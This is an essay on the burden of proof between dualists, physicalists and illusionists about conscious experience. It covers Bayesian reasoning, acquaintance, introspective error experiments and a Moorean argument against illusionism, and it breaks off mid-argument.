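# Subjectivity, First-Person Experience and the Burden of Proof between Dualists and Physicalists

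## The dispute and what a burden of proof is

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether conscious experience is part of the physical world. Dualists think that the taste of a lemon or the ache of a tooth, as felt by the person who has it, is something over and above the physical processes in that person's body. Physicalists think that everything, including experience, is physical or follows necessarily from what is physical. Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, dates the predominance of physicalism to the 1950s and 1960s. Before then, most philosophers seem to have been dualists or idealists (who think reality is fundamentally mental). In a 2020 poll of 1,733 professional philosophers, reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 52 per cent favoured physicalism and 32 per cent non-physicalism. Much of the dispute is about which side has to argue for its view. Many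 people feel that dualism starts with the greater burden of proof, which Gertler, in *Dualism*, attributes to the appeal of simple theories. Dualists answer that physicalists have yet to account for experience, which each of us knows better than anything else.

Suppose that Anna has burned her hand and lies in a brain scanner while a neurologist watches the activity on a screen. Anna thinks, "I am in pain." The neurologist thinks, "She is in pain." A dualist in the room thinks, "Her pain is not physical." Different evidence bears on each of these thoughts, so accepting or rejecting one doesn't settle the others, though people often argue as if it did.

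Anna's evidence that she is in pain is the pain itself, not what is on the screen, and nobody else in the room has that evidence. Many philosophers count her knowledge that she is in pain as direct and more certain than anything she knows about the scanner, though others dispute that.

The neurologist has to infer what Anna feels from her words, her grimace and her brain activity. The brain activity is informative only because earlier subjects told researchers what they felt while their brains were being measured. Gertler makes this point about tickles, arguing that nobody could have matched a pattern of neurons with a tickle without reports from people who introspect (attend to their own states and describe them). The inference is strong but not a deduction, since one can imagine without contradiction a person who behaves just like Anna and feels nothing. Hardly anyone thinks other people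 are actually like that. When PhilPapers asked 1,092 philosophers which groups have conscious members, 95 per cent accepted or leaned towards adult humans, and 0.18 per cent, about two people, rejected them.

The dualist's claim needs a different kind of support. In *The Nature of Subjective Experience*, a published conversation, McLaughlin and Sobrado (2026) consider a completed neuroscience in which a person has a certain experience if and only if their brain is in a certain state. McLaughlin, a physicalist, grants that this correlation would leave the central question open. The brain state might cause the experience, constitute it, or be the same thing under another description, or a basic law of nature might link two different things. Neither Anna's certainty that she hurts nor a more precise scanner would help choose among these possibilities.

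### The positions

A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like for someone to be in it, a phrase that Thomas Nagel's 1974 article on bats made standard. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, distinguishes this from abilities that are also called "consciousness", such as telling stimuli apart, reporting on one's own states and controlling one's behaviour. Pain in the functional sense is a reaction to harm that involves changes in physiology, attention and behaviour, while pain in the phenomenal sense is how the burn feels to Anna. From here on, "experience" refers to the phenomenal sense.

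Dualism today is mostly a view about properties, and few of its defenders believe in souls. Gertler states it in terms of the explanations physical science gives, which describe how things are arranged and how they act on one another. For example, the structure of water molecules and the forces between them fully explain why an ice cube keeps its shape in a glass and lukewarm water does not. Dualists say that experience is neither made up of such facts nor necessitated by them. Even given every fact about the arrangement and workings of Anna's brain, it is a further fact that she feels pain. Most dualists of this kind still think that laws of nature link brain states to experiences, so in the actual world anyone in Anna's brain state feels pain.

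Physicalists deny that there is any such further fact, but they disagree about what experience is. Mørch distinguishes identity theorists, who hold that pain is a particular kind of neural activity, from functionalists, who hold that it is whatever state plays a certain role, such as registering bodily damage and prompting a creature to avoid it. On the functionalist view, an insect or a robot could be in pain even if its internal workings were quite different from ours. The word "physical" also needs a definition. If it means what today's physics describes, physicalism is false, because today's physics is incomplete and partly wrong. If it means whatever a finished physics will describe, physicalism excludes nothing, since a finished physics might include souls. Mørch avoids both problems by requiring a completed physics that is roughly continuous with ours and does not treat consciousness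 as fundamental. This makes physicalism a definite thesis that could turn out to be wrong.

The dispute also has a third party, the illusionists. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares the three positions to ways of responding to someone who seems to move objects by thought alone. One could accept the power and rewrite physics to fit it, accept it and look for a known force behind it, or conclude that it is a trick and study how the trick works. Dualists take the first approach to experience, and most physicalists take the second. Illusionists take the third. They say that phenomenal consciousness does not exist and that the real task is to explain why it seems to. On their account, introspection gives a simplified and distorted picture of complicated brain processes, and we mistake the picture for a glimpse of inner qualities.

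Illusionists accept that something is the matter with Anna. *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (Frankish 2024) treats her pain in the functional sense as real and denies only an irreducibly subjective quality supposed to lie behind her reactions. This denial is more careful than the 2016 statement, which rejected "what-it's-like" properties outright, whether physical or not. Some physicalists think that introspection misleads us about some features of experience, for instance by making it seem private or beyond description, but they remain realists because they hold that the experience itself is real.

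Dualists and realist physicalists therefore agree about Anna's own claim but disagree about whether her pain is physical. An argument that experience exists helps a dualist only against illusionists, since realist physicalists such as McLaughlin already accept that it does. Illusionists seem to be a small minority. When PhilPapers asked philosophers about theories of consciousness, 4.5 per cent chose eliminativism, the option closest to illusionism, compared with 22 per cent for dualism and 33 per cent for functionalism. The 4.5 per cent figure probably understates the number of illusionists. Chalmers argues that a functionalist who defines consciousness wholly by its functions differs from an eliminativist only in how they use the word "consciousness".

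Physicalists also disagree about whether anyone could deduce experience from the physical facts. Those whom Chalmers calls type-A physicalists think that a perfect reasoner who knew all the physical facts about Anna would know everything about her pain, and that any appearance to the contrary goes away on reflection. Type-B physicalists admit an explanatory gap, meaning that no such deduction seems possible, but deny that it shows anything non-physical. They compare pain to water. The concepts of water and H2O are different, and chemists had to discover that both refer to one substance. In the same way, "pain" and some description of neurons may refer to one state. Yetter-Chappell writes in *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism* that most physicalists hold this view, and the poll is consistent with this. Asked about zombies, imagined physical duplicates of people that have no experience, 16 per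 cent called them inconceivable, as a type-A physicalist would, 37 per cent called them conceivable but impossible, and 24 per cent called them possible, as a dualist would.

The two kinds of physicalist have different burdens. A type-A physicalist has to defend a claim that most people find incredible, which Chalmers says would take exceptionally powerful arguments. A type-B physicalist does not have to defend that claim, but has to explain why the gap exists. Chalmers objects that the comparison with water is only partly helpful, because someone who knew all the physical facts could work out that water is H2O, whereas the identity of pain with a brain state would have to be added to the theory without explanation. The dualist also has to defend an assumption. To infer that experience is something more than the physical because we cannot deduce it from the physical facts, the dualist must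 assume that when some facts necessitate others, we could in principle see how. Gertler calls this the assumption that there are no brute necessities, and a type-B physicalist rejects it.

### Where the burden comes from

The idea of a burden of proof comes from the law. The Digest, a sixth-century compilation of Roman legal writing, preserves the jurist Paulus's maxim that proof falls on the one who asserts, not on the one who denies (*ei incumbit probatio qui dicit, non qui negat*, *Digest* XXII, 3, 2). Nieva-Fenoll (2022), in *Requiem for the Burden of Proof*, disputes the Roman origin of the burden of proof, attributing it to the procedure of medieval church and civil courts and considering it foreign to Rome's own systems of trial.

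The maxim gives little help in philosophy, because anyone who denies one thing asserts another. To deny that Anna's pain is non-physical is to assert that it is physical. Courts can place the burden on one side for a different reason, because they have to act whether or not they know the truth, and some mistakes are worse than others. The emperor Trajan is supposed to have ruled that it was better to leave a guilty man unpunished than to condemn an innocent one. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, explain criminal trials this way. The jury must acquit if it has reasonable doubts, even with no evidence of innocence, because protecting people's rights matters more in law than punishing every offender. In the same way, a sensible person stays off a ladder that nobody has checked, without having to believe it is unsafe.

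Nothing like this depends on whether pain is physical. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, argue that one-sided burdens are the exception, because law and formal debate do not aim at truth, and in ordinary reasoned discussion everyone who makes a claim should give reasons for it. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, similarly contrast courts, which must reach a decision, with critical discussion, where the goal is often only to raise or lower someone's confidence. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies that legal and everyday argument still share a structure of claim and challenge. That seems right, but sharing a way of taking turns does not give everyday argument a court's reason for favouring the defendant.

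### A duty to argue and a low prior

When philosophers say that one party bears the burden of proof, they may mean that the party has a duty to argue. Bodlović (2020) describes it as an obligation to support one's position once somebody challenges it. If you remark that dinosaurs are extinct, nobody should demand your evidence, but a person who contradicts you ought to say why, which saves time. Aijaz and colleagues compare the duty to the unwritten rules of conversation, such as answering a question, and like those rules it has exceptions. The burden can also pass back and forth. In one of their examples, a drill sergeant insists that a recruit is not in pain. The recruit cannot present the pain itself as evidence, but can point out that a girder has just fallen on him. If the sergeant persists, the burden of explaining passes to the sergeant.

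They may instead mean that a claim has a low prior, meaning it was improbable before anyone considered the evidence now under discussion. Heck (2017), answering a reader's question about the phrase, thought that philosophers who argue over the burden of proof are usually arguing about which position is more plausible to start with. A low prior takes evidence to overcome and does not pass to the other side when someone takes a turn in the conversation.

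The side with the low prior does not have to meet a stricter standard. Aijaz and colleagues point out that when truth is the only aim, whatever makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount, so the two cannot face different standards. If dualism has the low prior, the dualist needs more evidence to meet the same standard. Whether dualism does have a low prior is a substantive question, and physicalists usually answer it by citing the simplicity of their theory and the principle that physical events have sufficient physical causes. Saying that dualists must speak first does not establish either of these grounds.

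### Odds, and arguments from ignorance

Bayes's rule shows how a prior and new evidence combine. It is easiest to use in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, with H for the claim and E for the evidence,

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = (P(H) / P(not-H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)).

P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The rule follows from dividing the more familiar form, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), by the corresponding equation for not-H, which cancels P(E).

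*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) uses the example of testing a drug for toxicity. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in ten drugs of a certain kind is toxic, so the prior odds of toxicity are 1 to 9, and that the test gives a warning for 90 per cent of toxic drugs and 10 per cent of safe ones. A warning is then nine times as probable if the drug is toxic as if it is safe, which raises the odds to 9 to 9. The drug has only an even chance of being toxic, even though the test is good, because the prior was low. If there is no warning, a result nine times as probable for a safe drug as for a toxic one, the odds of toxicity fall to 1 to 81 and the drug is very probably safe.

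The second result is an argument from ignorance: nobody has found that the drug is harmful, so it is harmless. The reasoning is good in this case, although textbooks list this kind of argument as a fallacy, with examples like the one Hahn and Oaksford quote, "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook cases are weak rather than unsound. The difference is whether the test would have found something if there had been something to find. If a poor test gave a warning for 10 per cent of toxic drugs and 5 per cent of safe ones, the absence of a warning would have a likelihood ratio of 90 to 95, and the chance that the drug is toxic would fall only from 10 per cent to about 9.5. For ghosts, we have no good test, and the prior probability that they exist is low.

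Saying "you cannot disprove it" gives no support to a claim that nobody could disprove even if it were false. The lack of a disproof is then equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. A dualist who tells the neurologist "you can't show that Anna's pain is physical" has given no reason to think that it isn't. A physicalist does no better by saying that the scanner has never picked up anything non-physical, because scanners record physical activity and would record the same activity if lawful dualism were true. Some dualists, however, think that experience affects neurons in ways no physical cause accounts for. Those effects would leave traces for physiologists to find, so if physiologists look hard and find none, that is evidence against this kind of dualism.

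## Whether experience is known directly

Anna did not reason her way to "I am in pain", and she would think it odd if the neurologist asked her to prove it. Many philosophers think she could rightly refuse, because her own experience is the one thing she knows without argument. The idea goes back to Descartes, and later philosophers have used it to build a theory of how an experience can justify a belief. People also use it to support the stronger claims that we are never mistaken about how things feel to us, or that merely having a pain shows what pain is. Evidence against some of these claims does not count against others, so they need to be considered separately.

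### From the cogito to acquaintance

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), René Descartes set out to reject every belief open to the slightest doubt. His senses had misled him before, he might be dreaming, and a powerful deceiver might be feeding him false beliefs. But no deceiver could trick him into thinking that he existed if he did not, since there would be nobody to trick. This argument is called the cogito, after the Latin *cogito, ergo sum*, "I think, therefore I am". Descartes also held that he could be certain of his sensations. Even if he was asleep and there was no fire in the room, he certainly seemed to see light and feel heat.

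Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist and aphorist, thought that Descartes had claimed too much. We know that there are sensations and thoughts, he wrote, but we find no thinker behind them. He suggested saying "it thinks" as we say "it lightnings", and treated the "I" as something we assume for practical purposes (quoted in English in the essay *Lichtenberg Waste Books*, 2025). Bernard Williams, in *Descartes* (1978), doubted that we can stop at "it thinks". Suppose there is a thought that it is raining and a thought that it is cold. It does not follow that anything thinks it is both raining and cold, because the two thoughts may belong to different people. To say which thoughts go together, we need something that does the job of "I".

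Lichtenberg's objection concerns whether the thoughts have an owner, and does not affect the certainty that something is going on. That certainty matters to dualists and physicalists, who could disagree about Anna's pain in the same way even if nobody owned it. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, grants that getting from an experience to a self takes a further step, and suggests that the cogito might run in three stages, from "this experience has this quality" to "I have this experience" to "I exist".

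Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, had already admitted that he could not prove that consciousness exists. He thought proof was out of place because we know about consciousness more directly than we know about anything else. There is some sense in this, since a proof raises our confidence in its conclusion by starting from premises that we trust more. If Anna trusts nothing more than her belief that she is in pain, no proof could make her more confident of it. However, plenty of false claims also lack a proof, so anyone who exempts experience from proof has to explain what "directly" means and how directness gives a person a reason to believe something.

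Bertrand Russell gave the best-known explanation in writings of 1910 to 1912. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description*, he defined acquaintance as being aware of a thing directly, without inferring it or relying on any truths we know about it. We know other things only by description. Nobody now alive is acquainted with Jack the Ripper, whom we know only as whoever committed certain murders in London in 1888. Similarly, the neurologist knows Anna's pain as whatever is making her grimace, while Anna is acquainted with it.

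Acquaintance in Russell's sense is a relation to a thing, not a belief or judgment, so it is neither true nor false. You cannot be acquainted with something that does not exist, just as you cannot kick a ball that does not exist. This suggests a test: you are not acquainted with a thing if you could be in exactly the same state without it. You could be dreaming of the computer in front of you, so you are not acquainted with the computer. Most people who apply the test to a pain conclude that they could not be in that state without the pain. An illusionist would answer that a phenomenal pain could seem to be there when it is not.

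### How acquaintance could justify a belief

Being aware of a pain is different from having a justified true belief that one is in pain. Richard Fumerton, a contemporary defender of acquaintance, holds that getting from the awareness to such a belief requires three acts of acquaintance. Anna, for example, must be acquainted with her pain, with her thought "I am in pain", and with the correspondence, or fit, between the two. She is then directly aware of everything that makes the thought true, and her belief needs no support from any other belief.

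The requirement that you notice the correspondence between your belief and your experience is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Suppose there is a ten-sided figure in your visual field, and you believe this only because you think there always is one. You are aware of the figure and your belief is true, but you have no good reason for it, because you have not noticed that the belief fits the figure. Laurence BonJour has a similar account, except that he treats noticing the fit as a kind of judgment. This raises the question of what justifies that judgment. If the answer is a further judgment of fit, the series never ends. Fumerton avoids the regress by making awareness of the fit another case of acquaintance, which needs no justification because it is not a belief.

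On Chalmers's account, an experience can be part of a belief about it. Anna attends to the quality of her pain, forms a concept whose content is that quality, and applies the concept to the same experience. Chalmers calls the result a direct phenomenal belief and models its justification on ordinary inference. When Anna sees a blister and infers that she touched the stove, her belief has some justification if its content is suitably related to her belief about the blister, she holds it because of that belief, and she was justified in believing that she had a blister. In the direct case, the corresponding conditions are that the content of her belief mirrors the quality of the pain, the pain partly constitutes the belief, and she is acquainted with the pain. Chalmers thinks this does not work for properties like height, because your height does not become part of the concept "my height" as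 the pain becomes part of Anna's concept.

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked the whole idea that experience hands us knowledge in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), where he called it the Myth of the Given. He set out three propositions that the theorists of his day seemed to accept:

- Sensing something red entails knowing, without inference, that it is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to sense.
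- Everybody has to learn how to know facts of the form "this is such-and-such".

If all knowledge of facts requires learning, then sensing cannot both entail such knowledge and require no learning itself. Chalmers responds by denying that sensing entails knowing. A newborn with a burned hand feels pain, but it has no concept of pain, so it does not know that it is in pain. Adults also form no beliefs about most of their experiences. This response seems right, but it makes knowledge of one's experience depend on concepts, which people can misapply.

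BonJour, who later defended the Given, turned Sellars's worry into a dilemma. If direct awareness involves judging that something is so, the judgment needs its own justification. If it involves no judgment, it is hard to see how it could give a reason for any belief. Fumerton and Chalmers both accept that awareness involves no judgment. Fumerton connects it to the belief through a further awareness of the fit between the belief and the pain, while Chalmers holds that the pain is part of the belief itself.

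If acquaintance exists, these answers explain how an experience could support a belief without help from other beliefs. Fumerton says that he is acquainted with being acquainted. Other philosophers look for this relation in themselves and report that they don't find it. Chalmers says that we can treat acquaintance as a theoretical notion, which we infer because it explains several features of our knowledge of experience. That is a reasonable way to argue, but the philosopher's claim that Anna knows her pain without inference then rests on an inference itself, and is only as strong as the theory behind it.

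Acquaintance might also justify a belief without making it certain. Bayne argues in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments* that Chalmers cannot show that acquaintance makes beliefs certain. We are acquainted with many sensations that we are not attending to, and we are not certain about them. Certainty therefore also requires attention and a clear head, and we cannot be certain that we have these. Chalmers answers that this is a doubt about the belief, not about the pain. Anna may be able to rule out every possibility in which she is not in pain, even if she cannot be certain that she is in a position to do so.

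### Four claims about our knowledge of experience

When people say that nobody can be wrong about their own experience, they may have any of four claims in mind.

- The existence claim: I cannot be wrong that I am having some experience or other.
- The character claim: I cannot be wrong about what my experience is like, for instance that it is a burning pain and not a tingle.
- The authority claim: nobody else could ever be in a position to correct me about it.
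- Revelation: introspection shows me what experience is, so that by attending to a pain I learn what pain consists in.

The existence claim could be true even if all the others are false. If the character claim were true, nobody could rightly correct me. But the authority claim might hold even if I made mistakes, because they might be impossible for anyone to detect. I might also be infallible about how coffee tastes to me without knowing what a taste is made of.

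The physicalist D. M. Armstrong attacked the character claim in *Is Introspective Knowledge Incorrigible?* (1963) and again in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). He argued that a mental state is distinct from the awareness of it. If so, either could occur without the other, and introspection could be mistaken, as perception can. If someone presses an ice cube against your neck when you are expecting a hot iron, you may briefly judge that the sensation is one of heat.

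Chalmers replies that a direct phenomenal belief and the experience it concerns are not wholly distinct, because the experience is part of the belief. Such a belief cannot be false, but he makes clear that this saves very little of the character claim. When the ice touches you, you mistakenly apply your old concept of heat to a new sensation, and that kind of belief can be false. "I am in pain" can also be false, as can the belief that you are *not* having a certain experience. You can even be wrong about whether one of your beliefs is direct. That leaves beliefs like "this experience is like *this*", where the second "this" refers to the quality of the experience. They have content, since they would be false if you were feeling something else, but you cannot convey it to anyone who does not already know what you are feeling.

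Armstrong also imagined a technician who understood the brain perfectly and had grounds to reject a sincere report, which challenges the authority claim. A defender can reply with Gertler's point that such brain readings depend on earlier subjects' reports. This is a good reason not to reject reports wholesale, but it doesn't protect every report. If thousands of people in a certain brain state have reported cold, and one person who was bracing for a hot iron reports heat, the technician might reasonably believe the thousands. Sellars's account of how we come to talk about our inner states also supports the challenge. In his story, people first learn to ascribe such states to one another on the evidence of behaviour, and later learn to report their own without looking at the evidence. Since they learned this skill from others, they could still sometimes need correction from them.

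#### The two coffee tasters

Daniel Dennett's *Quining Qualia* (1988) describes two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who have spent six years keeping the taste of Maxwell House coffee constant. Neither enjoys the coffee any more. Chase says it tastes the same to him as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says his preferences are the same, but something has happened to his taste buds or his perceptual system, and the coffee no longer tastes the same to him.

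Dennett points out that each man could be wrong. Chase thinks that the coffee tastes the same to him and his standards have risen. But his standards might have stayed the same while the taste shifted too slowly for him to notice, or both might have changed. He cannot find out which by tasting the coffee again and concentrating, because his dislike of it now is compatible with all three possibilities. Other people may be better able to tell, by testing whether he still distinguishes other flavours as well as he used to or by checking his taste buds for damage, though Dennett doubts that such tests could settle every detail.

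Chase may misremember how the coffee tasted six years ago and still be infallible about how it tastes now, so the tasters do not refute the character claim when it is restricted to the present moment. But the restriction makes the claim much less useful. To call the coffee bitter is to say that it resembles other bitter things, and Chase knows that only by memory. He can be infallible only about the same wordless "it is like *this*" that Chalmers was left with. The tasters are a stronger objection to the authority claim, because whether Chase's experience has changed is a question about his experience, and his doctor may have better evidence on it than he has.

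#### Errors about the present

Schwitzgebel (2008) argued in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that people make large mistakes even about their current experience, with plenty of time to reflect. Many people think they see a wide area of the scene in front of them clearly, with some blur at the edges. When people fix their eyes on a point straight ahead while somebody slowly moves a playing card in from the side, most cannot make out the suit until the card is nearly in front of them. Many then change their minds about how much of their visual experience is clear. Even if the card tests only what they can identify, and not what their experience is like, those who change their minds about their experience were wrong about it either before the test or after it.

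Schwitzgebel's argument about thinking has the same form. Some people report that having a thought has a feel apart from any images, inner speech or emotions that come with it. Others look for this feel and report that there is none. Unless people differ enormously, one group is wrong about something its members can examine at any moment. But these cases don't show that introspection is generally poor, because they concern the edges of vision and the texture of thought, which people don't usually attend to. Anna's judgment that her hand hurts badly is more likely to be right. Bayne and Spener (2010), in *Introspective Humility*, defend introspection on roughly these grounds, arguing that some introspective judgments deserve much more trust than others.

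None of these errors undermines the claim that experience exists. The person with ice on their neck is wrong about what they feel, and the card player is wrong about how much they see clearly, but both are experiencing something. It is a separate question whether someone could seem to have experience while having none. Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, notes that the claim that if I seem to be having some kind of experience, then I am having some kind, looks undeniable even to people who accept that we are often wrong about which kind.

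#### Whether introspection reveals what experience is

The claim that would help dualists most is revelation, which says that attending to an experience shows you everything that it is. If attending to a pain does this, and it shows you no neurons, then pain does not consist of neurons. But acquaintance with an experience does not imply revelation. The encyclopedia discusses the example of a hen with 48 speckles. You may be directly aware of an appearance with many speckles without being in a position to know that there are 48, just as you can see that a car is dark without taking in its exact shade. Evan Fales, one of the acquaintance theorists the encyclopedia cites, accepts that deep puzzles can arise about things whose existence is beyond doubt.

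A defender of revelation could restrict it to simple qualities, such as the painfulness of pain, which have no speckles to miscount, but would still need a reason to think that introspection leaves nothing out. Pain does not seem like a brain process, but this is evidence that it isn't one only if it would seem like one if it were. If introspecting pain would be just the same in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the scanner that never detects anything non-physical. The defender can reply that introspection is unlike a scanner because we are aware of our pain directly. Physicalists dispute this, and feeling pain does not settle the dispute.

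### Experiments on introspective error

Psychologists have found that people miss surprising things about their own choices and perceptions. Each of these experiments is evidence about something specific, though philosophers often cite them against introspection in general.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons behind the choice. Each person saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected. People noticed only 13 per cent of the switches at the time, or about a quarter when later reports that something had seemed wrong are included. In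 the other cases, people explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The effect is called choice blindness.

Strictly speaking, this experiment bears on none of the four claims. The participants were wrong about which face they had picked and why, and neither is a fact about what an experience is like. Someone who gives a false reason for liking a face may still be right about how the face looks to them. But the experiment does show that people can sincerely and fluently give false explanations of their own minds, so sincerity and fluency are weak evidence that introspection is working.

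A later study comes closer to experience. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) invited 180 shoppers in a Swedish supermarket to taste two jams or smell two teas and say which they preferred. The researchers then secretly switched the samples and asked the shoppers to try their favourite again and explain the choice. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

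The shoppers faced the same problem as the coffee tasters, but over moments instead of six years. Most of them failed to notice the difference between two quite different tastes. This is evidence against the character claim if that claim includes comparisons, such as "this tastes as it did a moment ago". The experiment doesn't show whether each shopper was right about each taste while having it, and it gives no reason to think that they tasted nothing. It also counts against the authority claim, because the experimenters knew what was in the jars and so had better grounds than the shoppers for saying whether the taste had changed.

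Change blindness is the failure to see large changes in a scene. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, repeatedly alternated a photograph with an altered copy, showing each image for 240 milliseconds with a blank screen for 80 milliseconds in between. The copy might lack an object or show it in a different colour. People took 4.7 seconds on average to find a change to something of central interest in the scene, and 10.9 seconds if it was of marginal interest, even though the changes were large and people were looking for them. Without the blanks, they found the changes in about a second.

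This experiment does not establish that we see much less than we think, though many people take it to. If we did, the character claim would be false, since it seems to us that we see the whole scene in detail. But the observers might have experienced both versions of the scene in full and failed to compare them, because they had forgotten the first by the time the second appeared. In that case they were right about their visual experience at each moment and wrong only about whether it had changed. The data on search times fit both interpretations, but they do refute the belief that we would be bound to notice a large change in front of our eyes.

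### Thin and thick definitions

So the existence claim holds up best of the four. How much it helps settle the dispute between dualists and physicalists depends on what "experience" means in it.

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, gives a deliberately thin definition of phenomenal consciousness. He thinks the concept is too basic to break into parts, so he defines it by examples, as one might teach a child the word "furniture". The positive examples include seeing a page, tasting a drink, having a tune in one's head, feeling a moment of fear on the road and dreaming. The negative examples include the growth of one's fingernails, the absorption of fats in the gut, an intention to have lunch at 11:45 that one is not thinking about, and the processing of an image that flashes by too quickly to see. On his definition, phenomenal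 consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

Schwitzgebel intends the definition to leave theoretical questions open. It does not require experience to be private, indescribable, immediately apprehended or non-physical, and he suspects that none of these is true of all experiences. He asks only that a person be able to wonder, at least for a while, how experience is related to the workings of the brain. The definition does assume that the examples share one obvious feature, and Frankish has questioned this. In the summary of his dialogue given in *A dialogue with Ordinary Person Keith* (Downes 2023), people have no real answer when asked what seeing blue and feeling pain have in common. Schwitzgebel replies that we can use the word for whatever they share. This reply still depends on the small assumption that they do share something.

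A thick definition adds some of the properties that Schwitzgebel leaves out. Niikawa compares several such additions by asking whether anyone could reasonably doubt that experience exists under each definition. He holds that doubting a default view is reasonable only if one has a good reason to think it false. He starts with the what-it-is-like definition, on which a state is conscious if there is some way the person feels in virtue of being in it. A headache is conscious in this sense, but losing a hair usually is not. He finds no good reason to doubt that such states exist, and he thinks illusionists do not doubt it either when the definition's words have their ordinary sense.

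He then adds one condition to the definition at a time. If the definition says that experience *seems* different from anything physical, its existence is still beyond reasonable doubt, since an illusionist can agree about how things seem. If it says that experience *is* different from anything physical or functional, its existence can reasonably be doubted, because the reasons for accepting physicalism are then reasons to think that such experience does not exist. Its existence can also be doubted if the definition makes experience indescribable or knowable only by the person who has it, but many realists reject that definition. Niikawa concludes that illusionists and their opponents are mostly arguing about the meaning of a term. This conclusion fits Frankish's 2024 position better than the more sweeping denial in his 2016 paper.

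Even if Niikawa is wrong about the illusionists, his distinction shows how far certainty about experience extends. Let E be the claim that I have experience in the thin sense, and N the claim that this experience is non-physical. To have experience in the thick, non-physical sense is for both to be true, and the probability of that is

P(E and N) = P(E) × P(N | E).

If I am certain that experience exists (E), then P(E) = 1, and my probability that there is non-physical experience is P(N | E), the probability that experience is non-physical given that it exists. Dualists and most physicalists agree about E but disagree about this probability. Suppose Anna is certain that she is in pain and thinks it one-third likely that pains, if there are any, are non-physical. She should then be one-third confident that she has a non-physical pain. Her certainty that she is in pain does not raise that figure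 above one-third. Conversely, good reasons to doubt that experience is private or non-physical do not show that nobody is in pain.

Eric Thomson accuses Chalmers of this kind of slide in a blog post, *The meta-hard problem*. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers says he cannot prove that there is a further problem of explaining experience, beyond explaining what the brain does, because he cannot prove that consciousness exists. Thomson agrees that consciousness exists and that it is the same thing as experience, but he objects to defining experience as something more than the workings of neurons. Chalmers replied in the comments that he does not assume this. He points out that explaining heat and explaining how molecules move are different tasks, even if heat is molecular motion. He assumes only that experience exists and that one cannot tell just by thinking about it that it is some physical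 or functional process. His conclusion that experience is not physical comes from further arguments.

His reply shows that he doesn't assume dualism. But type-A physicalists reject his second assumption, which isn't about anything Anna feels. She can be certain that she hurts without having any view about what a perfect reasoner could deduce from the state of her neurons. Even if it is unreasonable to ask for proof that she is in pain, it may still be reasonable to ask for an argument that her pain poses a further problem.

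## Whether the obviousness of experience defeats illusionism

Illusionists agree that it seems obvious to us that we have experiences, such as the pain of a burned hand, but they think it would seem obvious even if we had none. Their opponents, the realists, often reply that the existence of experience is more certain than any premise an illusionist could use against it. If they are right, they can reject illusionism without finding the mistake in the arguments for it, and no illusionist could ever meet the burden of proof.

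### Moore's hands and Anna's pain

Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, puts the reply as an argument:

1. There are times when people feel pain.
2. Strong illusionism implies that nobody ever does.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

Strong illusionists deny that there is anything it is like to be us. Weak illusionists deny only that experience has some feature it seems to have, such as being non-physical, so the argument does not apply to them. Chalmers thinks the first premise is obviously true. He derives the second from the ordinary meaning of "feel", on which feeling a pain is having a conscious experience, and from the strong illusionists' claim that there are no conscious experiences.

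An illusionist who accepts pain in the functional sense, as Frankish did in 2024, can object to the second premise. Anna's brain registers the burn and makes her want it to stop, and the illusionist may be happy to call this feeling pain. Chalmers replies that Anna finds it obvious that the burn hurts in the phenomenal sense, not just the functional one. He advises illusionists to deny the first premise openly, as Daniel Dennett did in a 1978 paper on why nobody can make a computer that feels pain. If they grant that the burn really hurts, they still have to explain why a physical process comes with a feeling, which Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness. Strong illusionism was meant to get rid of that problem. So the argument works only if "feel pain" has its phenomenal sense throughout and it is obvious that people feel pain in that sense.

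The argument follows G. E. Moore's 1939 proof that there is a world outside our minds. *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* (Loginov 2024) compares the two. Moore argued that here is one hand, here is another, and therefore two human hands exist. He held that the premises of a proof must differ from the conclusion, the speaker must know the premises and not merely believe them, and the conclusion must follow. To get from hands to an external world, he relied on what we mean by calling a thing real. If I say that there is a soap bubble in front of me, I imply that it could have been there before I saw it and could still be there when I look away. In Loginov's restatement, there are two hands; if there are two hands, external objects exist; so external objects exist.

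Probability theory shows what this way of arguing can do. Let E be the claim that someone is in pain, and let A be the combined premises from which an illusionist deduces that nobody is. Since A and E cannot both be true,

P(A) ≤ 1 − P(E).

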